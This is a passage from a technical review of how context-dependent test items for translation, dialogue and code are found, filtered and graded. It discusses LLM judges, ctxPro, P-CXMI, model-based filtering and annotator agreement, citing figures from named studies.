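A judge that checks equivalence should follow the reference even when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. The evaluator has fixed the standard, and if the judge applies a different one to some questions, the scores can't be interpreted. This matters when facts have changed since the judge was trained, and when a test deliberately uses fictional answers. But references in real datasets can be wrong, and a judge that overrides a faulty one could accept a correct answer that the reference would reject. Lee and colleagues tested only whether judges follow the reference, so their accuracy figure counts every such correction as an error.

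Their breakdown by pairing still gives a rough idea of how much rescuing took place. If the true answer counts as right whatever the reference, every verdict under a swapped reference flips between right and wrong, and accuracy becomes $1-\text{ACC}^s$. On SciQ with random swaps, this accuracy is 64.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for GPT-5. No judge did better than 64.9% on any of the four datasets.

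A real faulty reference is also more likely to resemble a plausible swap than a random one. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted the true answer 6.3% of the time and the wrong answer that matched the reference 60.5%. These judges had instructions to grade against the reference, and asking them to look for errors in it might lead them to accept the true answer more often.

### Choosing between answers of similar quality

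Open-ended tasks need a judge that can compare several valid answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, with 15 responses to each, and collected 25 human ratings from 1 to 5 for every response. GPT-4o and Prometheus, a model built for grading, then scored the same 750 responses without references.

GPT-4o's scores for overall quality had a Spearman correlation of .434 with the average human ratings. When the researchers removed responses with unusually high or low ratings, the correlation fell to .277 on the 598 responses that passed the strictest filter. They conclude that language-model judges align less well with people when answers are about equally good.

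Much of that fall would happen with any judge, because a correlation shrinks when the range of quality narrows. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and filtering reduces the standard deviation of the human ratings to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

For ratings that follow a normal distribution, the strictest filter gives $u \approx 0.69$, which would lower the correlation from .434 to about .31. On these assumptions, the narrower range accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o becomes worse at judging similar answers, but with a correlation of .277, it is still a poor guide to which of them people would rate higher.

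The comparison of pairs is stronger evidence against using a language-model judge. The researchers also collected 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses and checked how well differences in the models' scores correlated with them. The correlation was .239 for GPT-4o and .431 for a score based only on how probable each response was under Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that wasn't instructed to judge anything. Among the 60% of pairs that people considered most similar in quality, the correlations fell to .179 and .246, respectively.

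The paper is better known for claiming that different models write very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* but do not re-examine the judges' ratings.

More recent judges vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a comparison of 18 judges on grading decisions hard enough to cause disagreement. Their accuracy, averaged over cases that should pass and cases that should fail, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using several judges helps less than one might expect because their mistakes overlap. In another study in the survey, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

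### Grading without a reference

A reference-free judge can accept any valid meaning, and no one has to write references for it. In WMT's 2025 comparison, GPT-4.1 without a reference ranked translation systems better than BLEU did, but it was worse than BLEU at comparing single passages. Translation is a favourable case because the source sentence states the facts that the output has to convey. An open question, such as who currently runs a company, comes with no such text, so the judge must rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong.

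In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge without references rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Such a judge would therefore be least reliable on strong models' mistakes and on hard problems, which matter most when comparing leading models.

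Written criteria can give the judge some of the fixed standard that a reference answer provides, without requiring a particular answer. For the invitation to go for a run, the criteria might be that the reply addresses the invitation and does not agree to run if the person replying has mentioned a sprained ankle. Both "sorry, not on this ankle" and "no, but come over for dinner" would pass. For a factual question, a criterion can state the fact, such as the name of the person who runs the company. If the criterion only requires an accurate answer, the judge has to supply the fact.

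Whoever writes the criteria still needs a source for those facts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to satisfy written criteria and then tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The models scored 35.9 when whoever wrote the criteria had reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not. The experiment measured how the criteria affected training, so it is only indirect evidence of how accurately the criteria score answers.

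Judges also misapply criteria. On medical criteria, a weak judge passed 10.3% of the cases that a panel of leading models failed, and failed 6.8% of those that the panel passed. On science criteria, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. A stronger judge makes fewer of these mistakes but cannot make up for requirements missing from the criteria. In the same medical experiment, after a model was trained with a strong judge, other judges grading without the criteria still ranked its answers below the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges were also language models, so doctors or patients might have ranked the answers differently.

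## How are context-dependent examples found automatically?

Context-dependent examples are rare in ordinary text, so researchers search large collections for them. They use linguistic rules, compare a model's probabilities with and without the context, or remove the examples that a model can solve without it.

### Why researchers have to search

Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, used a tool called ctxPro to search OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles in many languages. Among 22.5 million English lines with German translations, only 0.7% contained a word whose translation depended on a specific earlier word. Nearly all of these involved the pronoun "it", and the rest were sentences that leave out a verb. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 random lines would contain about 14 such lines.

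A change on so small a share of lines barely moves an average. If a system's score rises by $g$ points on a share $s$ of the lines and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by $s \cdot g$. When Wicks and Post gave the commercial translator DeepL the preceding sentences, it translated 25.2 points more of the German pronoun items correctly. The same gain on all of the 0.7% would raise the corpus average by

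$$0.007 \times 25.2 \approx 0.18 \text{ points}$$

A loss of 0.18 points on the other lines would cancel it completely.

News is only slightly richer in such cases. Wicks and Post also ran ctxPro on the news test sets that WMT used from 2019 to 2022, and found the following numbers of items:

| | German | Russian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines searched | 6,454 | 7,038 | 1,000 |
| Pronouns such as "it" | 135 | 64 | 13 |
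| Formal or informal "you" | 540 | 416 | 4 |
| Omitted verbs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noun endings | – | 14 | 1 |

The pronoun items make up 2.1% of the German lines, which is about three times their share in the subtitles. Even so, a gain of 25.2 points on them would add only about half a point to the average. Scoring the 135 items separately would show the gain, but the result would be noisy. For a system that gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, and for the 13 Polish items it is about 27 points.

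There are more items for "you," but formal cases outnumber informal ones by about seven to one. A system that ignored the context and always chose the formal word would therefore be right about 88% of the time.

### Linguistic rules

In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) built an earlier search pipeline only for translating "it" into German. The German pronoun is "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it stands for.

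The researchers used programs that link each English word to its German counterpart (word alignment), analyse the grammar, and identify which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference resolution). They kept a sentence pair from an earlier version of OpenSubtitles only if the aligner linked "it" to one of the three German pronouns, both pronouns belonged to a chain of references, and the nouns in those chains were linked to each other. These conditions removed most candidates, which the researchers accepted because the programs made many mistakes, especially in coreference.

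They drew 4,000 pairs for each German pronoun at random from those that passed. In the training data for their translation systems, "es" accounted for 70% of the links between "it" and the three pronouns. A system that always writes "es" would therefore do well on a natural sample but get only a third of the balanced set right.

In 2,400 of the 12,000 items, the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so no earlier sentence is needed. The noun is in the previous sentence in 7,075 items and further back in 2,525. Müller and colleagues knowingly kept these 2,400 items and expected systems without context to do well on them.

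#### The steps of ctxPro

Wicks and Post generalised this pipeline to seven languages paired with English and to more kinds of ambiguity. One item in the older test set shows how the steps work. The English sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair", and the German one begins with "Sie" because "it" refers to a bat, and the German word for bat, "Fledermaus", is feminine. Suppose the previous line was "There's a bat in the attic", and its German version translates "bat" as "Fledermaus" and "attic" as "Dachboden".

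1. Link the words of each sentence pair. This pairs "it" with "sie" and "hair" with "Haar", and every linked pair is a candidate.
2. Check that the English word is the pronoun "it".
3. Check that the German word is the pronoun "sie".
4. Run a coreference program on the English text to find what "it" refers to. Here the program returns "a bat", and the pipeline keeps the main word, "bat".
5. Check that this word is a noun and not another pronoun.
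6. Follow the word links from "bat" to "Fledermaus".
7. Check that the German noun is feminine and singular, as "sie" requires.

The last check also catches some mistakes from earlier steps. If the coreference program had chosen "attic", the pipeline would have discarded the item because the German word, "Dachboden", is masculine. But if the program had chosen a wrong noun whose German translation was also feminine, the item would have passed.

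Such checks matter because true cases are rare. If the pipeline wrongly accepted one line in a thousand, it would extract about 22,500 bad items from the German subtitles, compared with the roughly 150,000 items it extracted in total. In a small manual check of 100 French pronoun items, 92 were correct.

ctxPro selected only 6,003 of the 12,000 items in the older pipeline's test set. It rejected roughly a quarter of the items with "er" and "sie" and more than three-quarters of those with "es". Many of the rejected "es" items contained an "it" that stands for no particular noun, as in "It was your duty", so the earlier sentences had no bearing on the pronoun. The older pipeline was weakest on "es" because its German coreference program could not handle the word, so it had to rely on the English side alone. Some of the other rejections may be errors by ctxPro, which discards a valid item whenever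 one of its programs fails.

#### The five phenomena

ctxPro has rules for five kinds of ambiguity. The table gives the number of items it found in the subtitles for three of the seven languages.

| Phenomenon | Example | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" | 147,000 | 291,000 | 113,000 |
| Animacy | French "elle" becomes "she" or "it" | 80,000 | 145,000 | 66,000 |
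| Formality | "you" becomes "du" or "Sie" | 3.9 million | 5.7 million | 3.6 million |
| Omitted verbs | "now you do" becomes "now you know" | 4,414 | 27,600 | 39,100 |
| Noun inflection | "And other athletes" needs a case ending | – | – | 2.6 million |

The gender rules cover several grammatical cases. In German, for example, "it" can also become "ihn", "ihm" or "ihr". Animacy is the same problem in the opposite direction, when translating into English. In "Elle est dans la cuisine", "elle" can refer to a woman or a chair, so the translator has to choose between "she" and "it". Wicks and Post obtained the animacy items by reversing some of the gender items.

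Omitted verbs are hard to translate because English can replace a verb phrase with "do", "will" or "would", while many languages repeat the verb. In one subtitle, "And now you do" follows a line about needing to know something, and the French has "tu sais" ("you know"). The rule looks for one of the three English words linked to a verb that is not one of its listed direct translations, such as "faire" for "do". It then searches backwards for the previous use of the same verb. Wicks and Post suspect that German has few such items because its auxiliary verbs work much as they do in English.

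In Russian and Polish, a noun's ending shows its role in the sentence. "And other athletes" has no verb, so its role is unclear without the speaker's previous words, "Mostly work with the Knicks right now". The Russian translation therefore gives "athletes" the ending used after "with". The rule for noun inflection accepts any linked pair of nouns without an accompanying verb, so it finds millions of matches.

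Formality items are even more common because the rule matches almost every "you" without checking for a clue in the context. Many of these items are not context-dependent by the earlier definition. If the preceding lines don't show how well the speakers know each other, both "du" and "Sie" are valid, and the test marks one wrong only because the subtitler chose the other. The 0.7% figure therefore excludes formality items. Across all item types, ctxPro matched 18% of the German lines.

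Even 0.7% leaves out some lines that need an earlier word, because the pipeline has no rules for several other phenomena. For example, it does not check whether a translator uses the same word for the same thing throughout a text, or which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) also point out in *You Are What You Train* that the released data is only part of what ctxPro can find. They used the tool to label training data, and did not assume the unlabelled subtitles were free of context-dependent lines.

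#### Measuring distance instead of ambiguity

Rules can also run on the source text alone, before any translation exists. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, score each English sentence by how far back its people, places, organisations and pronouns lead. A name in sentence $i$ that first appeared in sentence $j$ has a distance of $i-j$. A pronoun in sentence $i$ that refers to a name in sentence $k$ has a distance of

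$$(i-k) + d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from sentence $k$ back to the first appearance of that name. The score for a sentence is the largest distance in it. In one example, John appears in the first sentence and again in the fourth, and the fifth is "She offered him coffee". The word "him" leads one sentence back to "John", and that "John" leads three further back, which gives a score of 4.

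By this measure, recent WMT test sets still consist mostly of passages with short distances. In WMT24++, the average distance was 3.8 for social media, 9.7 for news and 52.8 for literature. In WMT25, the literary average rose to 222.6 because the set included long stories.

Kim and colleagues state that a passage with a high score is certain to need distant context, but one with a low score is not necessarily easy. They base the first claim on a comparison with human coreference labels for 80 documents, in which their scores were too high in only 0.8% of passages. But this comparison tests the distances, and a passage can have a long distance without being ambiguous. The fourth sentence in the example, "John smiled", has a score of 3, although a French or German translator would need no earlier sentence to translate it. Similarly, the sentence just before "She offered him coffee" already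 names John, so a reader doesn't have to go back four sentences to interpret "him".

The measure also does not account for the target language, although context dependence often comes from a mismatch between two languages. For example, "It works well" is ambiguous when translated into French, where the pronoun needs a gender, but not when translated into a language with genderless pronouns.

### Model probabilities

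A rule-based search finds only the phenomena its rules cover. Researchers can use a translation model's probabilities to search without choosing the phenomena in advance. If a word depends on the context, a model that uses context well should give that word a higher probability when its input includes the context.

Pointwise conditional cross-mutual information, or P-CXMI, measures this change for one translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ with context $c$:

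$$\text{P-CXMI}(y,x,c) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x, c)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gives the translation. The same formula works for a single word if both probabilities are also conditioned on the words already translated in the sentence.

Take "It works well" after "I bought a car", with the reference "Elle marche bien". Suppose the context raises the probability of "elle" from 0.2 to 0.8. Its P-CXMI is

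$$\log \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

Scores are in nats because they use the natural logarithm. If the probability of "marche" falls from 0.50 to 0.45, its score is −0.11, and if the probability of "bien" does not change, its score is 0. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so its P-CXMI is the sum of the word scores, about 1.28 here.

The average over a whole test set is called CXMI. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) to measure how much translation models use the context they receive. They took both probabilities from one model, trained with varying amounts of context, because with two separate models, a difference in design or in the random starting point of training could be mistaken for an effect of the context. For English-to-German and English-to-French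 translation, the first additional sentence of context usually brought the largest gain, and further sentences added little or nothing. The models also used earlier translated sentences more than earlier English ones.

#### How P-CXMI revealed new phenomena

Fernandes, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Translation Require Context*, extended the measure to single sentences and words (P-CXMI) and used it to search for context-dependent examples. They trained a small model for each of 14 languages on transcripts of English TED talks and their translations, then computed the P-CXMI of words in human translations.

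They examined the results at three levels. First they averaged the scores by part of speech. German second-person pronouns, for instance, averaged 0.222, compared with 0.014 for all German pronouns and −0.010 for nouns. One would expect this if the model used context to choose between "du" and "Sie". Next they looked for particular words with high averages. Finally they read individual sentences containing the highest-scoring words, which can reveal patterns that no single word or part of speech explains.

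The researchers sorted what they found into five groups: pronouns, formality, omitted words, consistent translation of repeated terms, and verb form. Only the last was new to tests of this kind. English has one simple past form, so "They made his silly outfits" does not show whether Louis XIV's tailors did this once or habitually. The preceding sentence describes the people who worked for him, and the Spanish translation uses "hacían", the form for a continuing or habitual past action.

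People still had to interpret the high scores, so their expectations may have influenced the groups. But the scores led them to words they might not otherwise have examined.

The researchers then wrote rules for the five groups, which work without P-CXMI, and released them as MuDA, a set of programs that label words in translated documents. For example, a word receives the label for consistent terms if the same pair of English and translated words has already occurred at least three times in the document. A verb receives the label for verb forms only if its form is ambiguous and has already appeared in the document. Both rules are fairly loose, since a repeated term may have only one good translation, and an earlier verb in the same form may be unrelated to the later one.

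#### Why a low score can be misleading

P-CXMI can reflect a contextual clue only if the model receives the clue and has learned to use it. The models in *When Does Translation Require Context* received at most three earlier sentences, all from the translation, so a clue ten sentences back, or one that appears only in the earlier English sentences, could not affect the scores.

A less obvious problem arises when the model's usual guess happens to be right. Suppose that without context a model gives "il" a probability of 0.8 and "elle" 0.2, and that with a clear context it gives the correct pronoun 0.98. The scores are

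$$\log\frac{0.98}{0.8} \approx 0.20 \quad \text{for "il"}, \qquad \log\frac{0.98}{0.2} \approx 1.59 \quad \text{for "elle"}$$

Both items depend equally on context, because in each the context rules out one of the two pronouns. But a search for high scores would find the items with "elle" and miss most of those with "il". The resulting test would favour a system that wrote "elle" regardless of context.

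This may partly explain why the measure agrees only modestly with tests of specific phenomena. In 2021, Fernandes and colleagues compared each item's score with whether the model picked the right translation only when it had the context. The correlation was about 0.37 on Müller and colleagues' pronoun items. On two smaller French tests, it was 0.32 for pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice. A perfect correlation was unlikely because a sentence's score also includes small changes in words unrelated to the ambiguity.

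*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) tested P-CXMI more directly, by checking whether it could identify the words that need context. P-CXMI did well on sentences known to contain such words but worse on full test sets, especially where the context determined the choice between different words. The paper links this weakness to how rarely such cases appear in the models' training data.

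However, part of the drop probably comes from how the experiment turned scores into labels. It marked every word that scored more than one standard deviation above its sentence's average. Most sentences contain such a word even if none of their words needs context, so this cut-off produces false alarms however good the scores are. A measure that compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words, instead of just the reference word, did as well as P-CXMI or better.

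### Removing what a model can solve without the context

Researchers can also give a model only the immediate input and drop every item it answers correctly. The reasoning is that an item does not test the use of context if a model can answer it correctly without the context.

*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which a model completes a line of code that depends on another file in the same project. It has about 10,000 items in four programming languages.

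The researchers first used a rule to find candidates. When a file imported something from elsewhere in the project, they replaced the import with an empty stand-in and ran a program that checks code for errors. Any name the checker then reported as undefined had to be defined in another file. One item, for instance, needs the name "camel_to_snake", but the current file suggests "convert_camel_to_snake", and only the other file shows the right name. If the same name appeared several times, the researchers kept only the first occurrence, because a model could copy the later ones from the current file.

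They then had StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, complete each line from the current file alone, and removed the items where its output matched the original exactly, which were less than 10% of the total. The table shows how often five models later matched the original Python code when given only the current file, and when also given code retrieved by a search of the rest of the project.

| Model | Current file only | With retrieved code |
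|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B (used as the filter) | 0.19% | 8.18% |
| CodeGen 350M | 2.70% | 6.98% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 4.77% | 11.74% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 6.75% | 13.28% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 8.82% | 15.72% |

Without the other files, the filter model scores almost nothing because the researchers removed the items it could solve. The smaller CodeGen model scores 14 times as high, and the largest StarCoder model solves 235 of the 2,665 remaining Python items. The retrieved code appears to raise the filter model's accuracy 43-fold, but it raises the other models' accuracy by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. Researchers should therefore exclude the filter model when estimating how much the context helps. A benchmark filtered with a weak model may also become a poorer test of context as models improve, since stronger models can guess more of the answers without it.

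Solving an item once is also an unreliable sign that the item needs no context. The largest StarCoder model solved 235 items without the retrieved code. When given that code, it failed on 192 of them and solved 376 new ones. The search may have returned misleading code for many of the 192, but the set of solved items can still change greatly with the prompt.

#### Lucky guesses and hard items

This kind of filter removes some items that do need context. Suppose a French pronoun test has 60 items where the context requires "il" and 40 where it requires "elle", and the filter model always writes "il". The model gets the first 60 right without using context, so the filter drops them. The remaining 40 all require "elle", and a system that always writes "elle" scores 100%. Code is less vulnerable to this because programmers can choose from so many names that a model rarely guesses the right one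 by luck.

Removing items that models can predict also keeps items that are hard for reasons other than context dependence. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected passages from novels and asked for the last word of each. To save money on human checks, they first excluded passages where any of four language models gave that word a probability of 0.00175 or more, about 1 in 570. They assumed that models of that time could predict such words mainly from the nearby text.

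People who then read the whole passage still failed to guess the word in 84% to 86% of the remaining cases. These figures are based on one guess per passage and count good synonyms as failures, so they overstate how many passages were unpredictable. Even so, in most of the passages the filter kept, the word was hard to guess with or without the context. Only about one passage in 25 passed the full selection, which also checked that people could not guess the word from the last sentence alone.

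To separate these cases automatically, a filter would need to test a model on each item twice, once without the context and once with it. If the model fails without the context and succeeds with it, that is better evidence that the item depends on context than the first failure alone. But keeping only such items would also remove those that need context and are too hard for the model, which are often the most useful for testing stronger systems.

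### What each method misses

The table shows the differences on particular items. It assumes a French translation model that writes "il" unless the context indicates otherwise, and a conversation model that answers every invitation with "Sure, what time?" when it has no context. The last two items both use the earlier invitation to go for a run, but with different messages before it.

| Context and reference | Needs context? | Rules | P-CXMI | Removal |
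|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car ("voiture"); "Elle marche bien" | Yes | Found | High | Kept |
| A bicycle ("vélo"); "Il marche bien" | Yes | Found | Low | Removed |
| A sprained ankle; "Sorry, not on this ankle" | Yes | Missed | High | Kept |
| The rain has stopped; "Great, no more rain, let's go" | No | Ignored | High | Kept |

The pronoun rules find both French items because they do not depend on what a model would guess. They miss the sprained ankle example because no pronoun, omitted verb or noun ending makes the reply ambiguous. A reader has to know that people with sprained ankles should not run, and such knowledge seems very hard to put into a list of rules.

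P-CXMI and removal both correctly flag the ankle example as context-dependent, but they also flag the rain example, which isn't. P-CXMI is high for the rain example because the reply repeats a word from the context, which makes it easier to predict, even though the context doesn't rule out any other reply. P-CXMI measures how much the context helps to predict one reference, but under the definition, an example is context-dependent when the context makes other outputs wrong.

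The filter keeps the item about the rain because "Sure, what time?" does not match the reference, even though it is a good reply. Single-reference scoring makes the same error when it marks down a valid output. In an open-ended task, a model can fail to reproduce the reference for almost any item, so a filter that requires a match would remove very few items. Using a good judge model to decide which answers are correct would help, but only if the judge is given the context.

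These weaknesses are one reason to combine methods. *When Does Translation Require Context* uses probabilities to discover phenomena and rules to label them. CrossCodeEval first applies a rule to establish that the answer depends on another file, so the model used in its filter only has to identify the cases that are easy to guess.

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) instead prompts a language model to judge the need for context directly. The model receives a sentence and its context, rates the dependency from 0 to 12, and labels the risk as one of grammar or meaning. It must also describe a case in which a translation made without the context would fail. This method is closer to the definition than measuring a rise in probability, because the prompt asks for an output that the context would rule out. A language model can still overlook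 a real ambiguity or invent one, but a bilingual reader can check the failure it describes.

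## How are test items filtered by hand, and how reliable is the result?

Automatic searches return some candidates that contain mistakes and others that can be answered without the context, so researchers often ask people to check them. For each candidate, an annotator decides whether the text is well formed, whether the input alone allows more than one answer, whether the context determines the answer, and whether the reference is correct.

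### Four decisions about each item

Two English sentences discussed in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Castilho, Popović and Way, 2020) show how much these decisions depend on the target language. "I put it in my car" follows the question "What did you do with the suitcase?" A French translator needs that question to know that "it" is feminine, like "valise". "So I ordered a replacement", from a user review, has the same Portuguese translation whether a man or a woman wrote it. In Serbian the verb is "naručio" for a man and "naručila" for a woman, and nothing in the review indicates the writer's gender.

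| Decision | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text well formed? | "I put it in my car" | "You know more about signatures than most of them put together", a subtitle in which "signatures" is probably an error for "serial killers" |
| Is the answer open without the context? | "I put it in my car", into French | "So I ordered a replacement", into Portuguese |
| Does the context settle it? | "I put it in my car", into French, after the question about the suitcase | "So I ordered a replacement", into Serbian |
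| Is the reference right? | "Je l'ai mise dans ma voiture", with the feminine "mise" | "Je l'ai mis dans ma voiture", with the masculine "mis" |

In conversation, context rarely leaves only one valid reply. For example, someone with a sprained ankle is unlikely to agree eagerly to a run, but could decline in many ways. Annotators can therefore only check whether the context rules out replies that would otherwise be acceptable, and whether the reference still fits.

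### How well do annotators agree?

Castilho and colleagues showed people 300 English sentences in isolation, taken equally from user reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*. They asked whether each person could translate each sentence into their own language confidently enough to publish it. For 107 sentences, more than 40% of the answers were "no". They dropped 12 of these, which were incomplete or had no preceding sentence, and showed the other 95 again with the two sentences before them. For 22 of those 95, more than 40% of the answers were still "no".

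A cut-off of 40% is low, since most respondents may have found such a sentence translatable. But a strict cut-off would have kept very few sentences, because only 1% to 2% of the isolated sentences had more than 80% agreement on "no". Much of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because the participants translated into 18 languages. A Serbian and a Portuguese speaker who disagree about "So I ordered a replacement" are both right. A fair measure of reliability would compare people who translate into the same language, but nine of the languages had only one participant.

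People also answered "no" for reasons other than missing context. Faults in the English text made up 16.6% of the reasons they gave for the isolated sentences, and words they didn't know made up 9.9%. Among the 22 sentences that stayed unresolved, these shares rose to 20.9% and 21.3%, while gender fell from 20.9% to 7.0%. A filter that kept the sentences people found hardest to translate would therefore keep a good deal of faulty English.

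Whether the context settles an answer also depends on how much of it the annotator sees. In a closer analysis of Portuguese and Serbian, one or two preceding sentences resolved 30% to 60% of the problems. Between 5% and 15% of sentences needed up to ten preceding sentences, and 5% to 25% needed up to ten following ones. Some problems needed a picture or knowledge of who was speaking. Annotators should therefore see exactly the context the tested systems will receive. If they see more, they will approve items that no system could solve.

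Annotators can also agree about answers while disagreeing about which items have an answer. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated a test in which each sentence has a blank to fill with one of two nouns. In one item, a door opens more loudly than a window because the ____ "had less grease on its hinges". While translating the 1,767 items, they found and repaired 89 (5%) that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Two annotators then chose a noun for each Estonian sentence or marked it "undecidable".

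Their agreement on these labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. However, one annotator marked 22 items undecidable and the other marked 106, with only eight in common. For the decision that matters to a filter, decidable or not, these counts give

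$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.937 - 0.929}{1 - 0.929} \approx 0.11$$

The number of items removed therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining the two annotators' opinions. Dropping every item that either flagged would remove 120, and dropping only those that both flagged would remove eight.

Giving annotators the context does not guarantee that they use it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) timed people as they rated translations. They spent an average of 76 seconds on a segment shown alone, 61 seconds on one shown within its document, and 56 seconds on one surrounded by incoherent text. The last figure suggests that many of them weren't reading the surrounding text closely. Those who saw real documents agreed most about documents as a whole but least about single segments, which are what annotators must judge when they filter test items.

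*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021) describes a design that guards against this. Twenty freelance translators chose between two French versions of each English sentence, given zero to five preceding sentences in both languages as context, and highlighted the words that helped them decide. If translators pick the right version about half the time without context and nearly always with it, the item passes two of the four tests without anyone having to judge whether it is ambiguous. The highlighted words show whether the translators relied on the clue the researchers intended.

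### Selecting for quality or for a single answer

Even careful hand filtering can produce a poor test of context use if raters are asked to judge something else. For the Twitter test set behind weighted BLEU, Galley and colleagues had three raters score each of about 33,000 exchanges for conversational quality. They kept the 4,232 exchanges (13%) that averaged at least 4 out of 5 and used half of them as the test set.

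This filtering removes incoherent exchanges but does not favour those in which the reply depends on the earlier post. Suppose someone writes "The rain has stopped", a friend suggests a run, and the reply is "Sure, what time?" All three raters could give the exchange full marks, though the reply would be just as good without the remark about the rain. A high score on such a test set is therefore evidence that a system writes good replies, but not that it uses the earlier post.

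The threshold also lets through some exchanges whose first ratings were high by chance. The researchers later collected two more ratings per exchange and kept those whose averages then fell below 4. For example, an exchange rated 5, 4 and 3 just passes, but two more 3s would lower its average to 3.6.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, filtered in the opposite direction, removing every question that needed its answer options as context, such as "Which of the following options is correct?" They did this because they wanted to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones by hiding the options. They also removed questions with more than one correct answer.

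The researchers drew mainly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 exam-style questions. A language model first cut these to 5,500, from which the researchers took a sample of 800, balanced across subjects. Two of them then rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had a unique answer. They kept the 493 questions (62%) that each of them rated at least 4 on both criteria. They also kept 126 (64%) of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, after discussing their disagreements and revising some ratings. The work, including grading models' answers, took about one minute per question for MMLU-Pro and five for GPQA-Diamond.

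A single reference is a fair standard for questions like these, because every correct answer means the same thing. Chandak and colleagues found that even small language models could then compare answers with the reference about as consistently as people did. They say this result doesn't extend to questions with several correct answers. The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost fewer.

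### Checking automatic filters by hand

When an automatic filter produces too many items to check one by one, researchers can inspect a sample. Wicks and Post reviewed 100 French pronoun items that their rule-based tool, ctxPro, had extracted from subtitles. They judged 92 correct, three doubtful and five wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct items is about 85% to 96%, and the sample covers only French pronouns.

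Two of the five wrong items contained a pronoun that refers to nothing, as in "What is it?" in the sense of "What's wrong?" In the third, the software misidentified the people that "they" referred to. In the fourth, it paired the English word "discipline" with the French "espionnage". The fifth was the subtitle about "signatures". The third error is less harmful than the first two, because the item's reference still has the right pronoun, "ils", and only the record of where the clue lies is wrong. The items whose pronoun refers to nothing shouldn't be in the test, because no context can settle the pronoun's gender.

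The 5,997 items that ctxPro rejected from Müller and colleagues' German pronoun test are harder to assess. Wicks and Post estimate that it rejected roughly 25% of the items with "er" and "sie" and over 75% of those with "es". A quarter of the 8,000 items with "er" and "sie" is 2,000, which leaves 3,997 rejections for the 4,000 items with "es". Either ctxPro rejected nearly all of the items with "es", far more than 75%, or it rejected well over a quarter of the others.

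Wicks and Post blame older software and looser checks for letting in items such as "It was your duty", which a system can get right without the context. But they don't say how many of these items there are, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were correct.

A sample of accepted items, like the 100 French ones, cannot show how many good items a filter discards. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, could estimate both how many good items their filter discarded and how many bad ones it kept, because they sampled candidates before filtering. Their benchmark tests whether a language model's predictions are logically consistent. For example, a model that predicts that a golden retriever is a dog should also predict that it is a mammal. For each of five logical relations, another language model screened 2,000 generated candidates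 for sentences that were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things, and kept between 915 and 1,468. Two annotators then judged 50 candidates per relation.

| Relation | Both annotators accepted | Model accepted | Model's choices that each annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 78% | 44% | 91% and 95% |
| Transitivity | 86% | 56% | 100% and 100% |
| Negation | 62% | 46% | 96% and 96% |
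| Exclusive categories | 84% | 76% | 95% and 97% |
| Exclusive locations | 46% | 50% | 88% and 92% |

The model rarely accepted a bad item, but it rejected many good ones. For implication, the annotators accepted 39 of the 50 candidates. The model accepted 22, at most 20 of which both annotators approved, so it discarded at least 19 of the 39 good items. This is harmless if new candidates are easy to produce and the losses are random. But if the model tends to reject unfamiliar items, the finished test will be too easy for language models. No one checked whether the items depended on context, so the result supports using a model to judge whether an item is well formed and correct, but not whether it needs context.

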